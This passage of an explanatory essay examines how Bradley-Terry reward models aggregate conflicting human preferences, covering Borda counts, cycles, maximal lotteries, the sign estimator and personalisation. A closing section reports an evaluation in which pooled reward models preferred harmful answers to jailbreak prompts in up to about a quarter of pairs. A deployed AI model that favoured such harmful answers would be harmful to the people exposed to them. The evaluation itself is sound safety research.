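P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

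log-odds(A beats B) = r(A) − r(B).

The log-odds therefore add along a chain of options:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] = r(A) − r(C).

If people prefer A to B by two to one, and B to C by two to one, the model has to predict that they prefer A to C by four to one. The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, so the model can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

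Real groups can have cycles even if every member is consistent. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use three people who rank colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third | Green | Blue | Red |

Red beats blue by two to one, blue beats green by two to one, and green beats red by two to one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) calculate in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the log-odds around such a cycle sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.1, instead of zero. The best-fitting reward model gives all three colours the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The same kind of mismatch appeared in the geometric construction of Shapley values, when no function on the corners could produce the changes along the edges.

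A different formula for turning rewards into probabilities wouldn't capture cyclic preferences, because any single score ranks the options, and a ranking can't contain a cycle.

### The Borda result

In a Borda count, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to many people's pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can give each option any score.

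Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate must equal its average observed win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering the option's reward would improve the fit. An option's predicted win rate against the same set of rivals rises with its reward, so the options with the highest observed win rates get the highest rewards.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted reward ranks answers in the same order as average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, under a mild condition on that distribution. The usual method therefore works well if disagreement is just noise that affects all answers alike, but it can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others.

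Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example with five voters. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. An option gets one point against a rival for each voter who ranks it higher. Red gets 2 points against blue and 5 against green, for a total of 7. Blue gets 3 against each rival, for a total of 6, and green gets a total of 2. Red wins, although three of the five voters put blue first.

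Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes shows what adding log-odds does to them:

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first colour | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |

The model can't match all three percentages, so it gets the direction of one comparison wrong. The rewards of red and blue differ by only 0.3, but training can magnify the gap. If the two answers start out equally likely and the penalty for changing the language model is weak enough that training multiplies rewards by 10, red becomes about 21 times as likely as blue.

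Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red's victory as a failure, because a majority prefers blue to each alternative. That isn't obvious. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while two voters put blue last. These two sets of utilities fit the same rankings:

| | Three voters: blue, red, green | Two voters: red, green, blue | Total for red | Total for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue divides people | 1, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
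| Blue is widely liked | 1, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.6 |

Red is the better choice in the first case and blue in the second, but we can't tell from the rankings which case we are in.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also reward insincere answers. If the three voters who prefer blue pretend to rank red last, red's score falls to 4 and blue wins with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists resistance to this kind of manipulation as one of the field's open problems.

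### Near-copies

When the only options are red and blue, blue wins by three votes to two. Adding green makes red the winner, because it gives red five extra points and blue only three. Every voter ranks green directly below red, so green could be a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the same answer.

Copies of an option can change the result even if nobody can tell them apart. If three exact copies of blue are added to the three colours, and voters toss a coin between copies, red has 13 points and each blue has 13.5. Blue wins again, although no voter has changed their mind about any colour. Language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so a reward can depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

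The copies affect the result because a Borda count adds up wins over whatever rivals are present. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, the copies would have no effect, because every selection of pairs would give the same differences in reward.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. Each answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closest to it, so near-copies share a weight instead of each counting in full. The developer has to choose how to measure the distance between two answers. With a poor measure, two answers that differ in an important way could be counted as if they differed only in wording.

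### Strength that nobody recorded

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants in the United States. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students with low incomes. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. The average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But if every user compares the two answers, 80% of the comparisons favor the answer that omits the grant, and the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

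The error arises because comparisons don't record how strong each preference is, not because of addition. If the grant were worth only 2 units to low-income students, the average would be −0.4 and leaving it out would be right, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone.

The problem can arise without any disagreement between people. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that can't distinguish three tasks and has to use the same style for all of them. With numbers chosen to fit their example, the utilities are:

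| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Style B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Style C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Style C isn't the best on any task but is easily the best overall. The comparisons favour A because they don't show that A's two wins are narrow and its loss is large. Zhao and colleagues argue that, for this reason, training on preferences may discourage careful reasoning. A model that keeps checking its work can look clumsy on most problems and still be more reliable overall.

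Better questions could supply some of the missing information. If half the people choose each answer, one comparison per person isn't enough to tell whether they are all indifferent or split into two camps with strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of voter under fairly mild conditions. The time people take to choose also gives clues about how strong their preferences are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for comparing three answers at a time. All of these methods make data collection more demanding, and none provides a common unit for comparing two people's utilities.

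### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose assigning a probability to each answer, which makes a lottery, instead of choosing a single winner. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each and subtract the number of people who prefer the second answer from the number who prefer the first. A lottery is maximal if this difference is, on average, at least zero against every other lottery.

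In the five-voter example, the maximal lottery always picks blue, which beats both other colours. For Ana, Bob and Carla, it picks each colour a third of the time, so the cycle remains but no colour has to be named best. Nash learning from human feedback approximates a maximal lottery by training a language model to produce answers that people prefer to those of a competing model, without first turning the comparisons into a single reward.

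Halpern and colleagues bound how much average utility each method can lose. They assume that utilities run from 0 to 1 and that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sharpness η, where a large η means that people nearly always choose the answer with the higher utility. For large η, the best answer can have about η times the average utility of the Borda winner, and possibly more. No method that sees only one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a factor below about η/2, which maximal lotteries achieve. When η is 20, the worst-case factor is about 10 for maximal lotteries and at least about 20 for Borda. The choice of voting rule can therefore matter a lot, but much of the possible loss comes from not knowing how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

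Maximal lotteries therefore have the same problem with the Pell Grant. When there are only two answers, they pick the one the majority prefers, however much the minority needs the other. When preferences form a cycle, they also give different users different answers to the same question. That may be fine for a favourite colour but not for a safety policy. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

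### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single reward but changes how developers fit it. The paper first shows that the standard fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences, assuming that utilities are linear and that differences between the compared answers follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, which is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time.

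Aouad and colleagues' formula implies a ceiling on each person's influence, because the weight on a person's preferences shrinks only about as fast as the strength of those preferences grows. If one person's utility differences have a standard deviation of 1 and another's are ten times as large, the second person has about 1.9 times as much influence. This contradicts Aouad and colleagues' conclusion that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored.

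The sign estimator counts only whether the reward ranks each pair as the person did, regardless of the predicted margin. With enough data, it agrees with the majority on every pair if a single ranking can do so. The majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, so that someone who likes an answer more than average is balanced by someone who likes it less by the same amount.

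In a simulation with artificial personas modelled on real people, the new estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true utility weights from 63° to 41°. Aouad and colleagues didn't impose symmetry on the personas, which is encouraging, but 41° is still a large error.

The sign estimator doesn't solve the example used to motivate it. Suppose 70% of users prefer an answer by 1 unit of utility and 30% dislike it by 100 units. The average utility is −29.3, but the answer still wins about 51% of noisy comparisons. The standard fit ranks it higher, and so does the sign estimator, because these preferences aren't symmetric. The sign estimator also converges more slowly than standard estimators. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data,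 compared with typically four times for standard estimators.

### Keeping groups apart

Even with a perfect average of people's preferences, the chatbot would give every applicant the same advice about the Pell Grant, when it could mention the grant only to the people who need it. Using one score for everyone causes this problem, however the score is calculated.

Developers can instead train a separate reward model for each group, or a shared model that adapts to each person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes a method that infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward depend on it. Halpern and colleagues note that such methods usually place people in a small shared space, because no one person provides enough comparisons to train their own model from scratch.

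Personal models require the developer to know which comparisons came from the same person, which raises privacy questions that anonymous data avoid. They can also reinforce the views a user already has. And they don't help when people have to share one outcome. If two patients need the only available kidney, someone still has to decide who gets it, even if each patient has a chatbot that agrees with them.

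### Linear utilities and limits on harm

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study shared decisions of this kind in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features, and that each person has their own weights. A model's impact is then a list of how much more or less of each feature its decisions deliver than random choices would.

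Suppose a food charity's model delivers 0.2 more nutrition and 0.1 less convenience than random choice. Someone who gives nutrition a weight of 3 and convenience a weight of 1 gains 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and someone with weights of 1 and 4 loses 0.2, so the total gain is 0.3. Welfare is a complicated function of the model's parameters, but everyone's welfare is linear in the model's impact on nutrition and convenience, so finding the model with the highest total welfare becomes a linear problem.

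This makes it easy to add limits. A developer can look for the highest total among models that harm no person or group by more than a chosen amount. In Diamond's example, requiring at least 0.4 expected utility for each person rules out the certain award and allows the coin toss. The developer still maximizes the sum, but the limit rules out some unequal distributions. However, someone has to choose the limit, and the method needs each person's utilities on a common scale, which pooled comparisons don't provide.

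Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider following the preferences of one person chosen at random. Nobody gains by lying under this rule, and a single model can match its average impact. They applied their methods to people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model answers and trolley problems. These applications are useful for comparing rules, but they don't test how a deployed system behaves.

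A linear reward can also misrank answers if it has too few features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward fitted to fixed features can rank an answer below another that everyone considers worse. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and weights that fit the others well can reverse the pair everyone agrees on. A Borda count would never do this, so the failure comes from restricting the form of the reward. Training the features along with the weights makes the model more flexible, although later work found the same failure in some richer reward models.

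### Would a richer representation help?

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's error into two parts and examine how each changes as the model learns to distinguish more answers. Embedding loss arises when the model represents two different answers identically and so must give them the same reward. Agreement cost arises when the model can distinguish the answers but no single set of scores fits people's preferences among them. Distinguishing more answers reduces embedding loss but can reveal cycles in those preferences that a coarser model had hidden.

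One example is a cycle in which each of three answers beats the next with probability 2/3. A reward model with only one feature can't distinguish the first answer from the third, and its whole error is embedding loss. With a second feature it can distinguish all three, and its whole error is agreement cost. The total error is the same because in both cases the best rewards are equal for all three answers.

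In tests on artificial data and on three real datasets (jokes, sushi and chatbot answers), a medium-sized representation often gave the lowest total error. Dong and colleagues take this as support for their trade-off. But if a more detailed representation keeps everything in the coarser one, the best possible reward can't get worse, because it doesn't have to use the extra detail. So the rise in error for large representations probably comes from limited data or imperfect training. Developers can still use the split to judge whether more features could help. If most of the error is agreement cost, they won't, and the developer needs something other than one score for everyone.

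### Evidence from harmful answers

Most of this work consists of proofs, invented examples and simulations. The most direct link to safety is an experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training a chatbot. People were asked to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on all of them receives no label showing which instruction applied to which comparison.

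They gave each reward model pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. One answer in each pair was safe and the other was harmful. They also tested how well each model judged helpfulness on harmless prompts:

| Training data and method | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
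| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores per answer | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same range, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, which estimates how much an answer's score might vary with information the model doesn't have, such as the instruction. Judging an answer by the lowest 1% of its range penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by the other, somewhat like requiring an answer to meet every criterion in a rubric. Scoring answers this way more than halved the preference for harmful answers without lowering accuracy on helpfulness, though that accuracy was 2 points below the ordinary pooled model's.

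The method also detected the conflict without any information about it. The answer itself explained a share of 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. A developer could use such a drop as a warning before training a chatbot.

This is good evidence that pooling conflicting judgments can make a reward model favour harmful answers, but weaker evidence against Borda counts. The pooled model's 25.1% is close to 28%, the midpoint between the two models trained on a single kind of comparison, so a reward based on average utility might have done no better. The conflict was also between two instructions, not between groups of people with different values.

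Siththaranjan and colleagues tested which answers the reward models preferred, but they didn't train chatbots on those rewards. To isolate the effect of the voting rule, a developer could ask people which answer they prefer and how strongly. One reward model could then learn from the average strengths and another from the comparisons alone. Training a chatbot with each reward model and measuring how often it complies with harmful requests would show whether the difference matters for safety.
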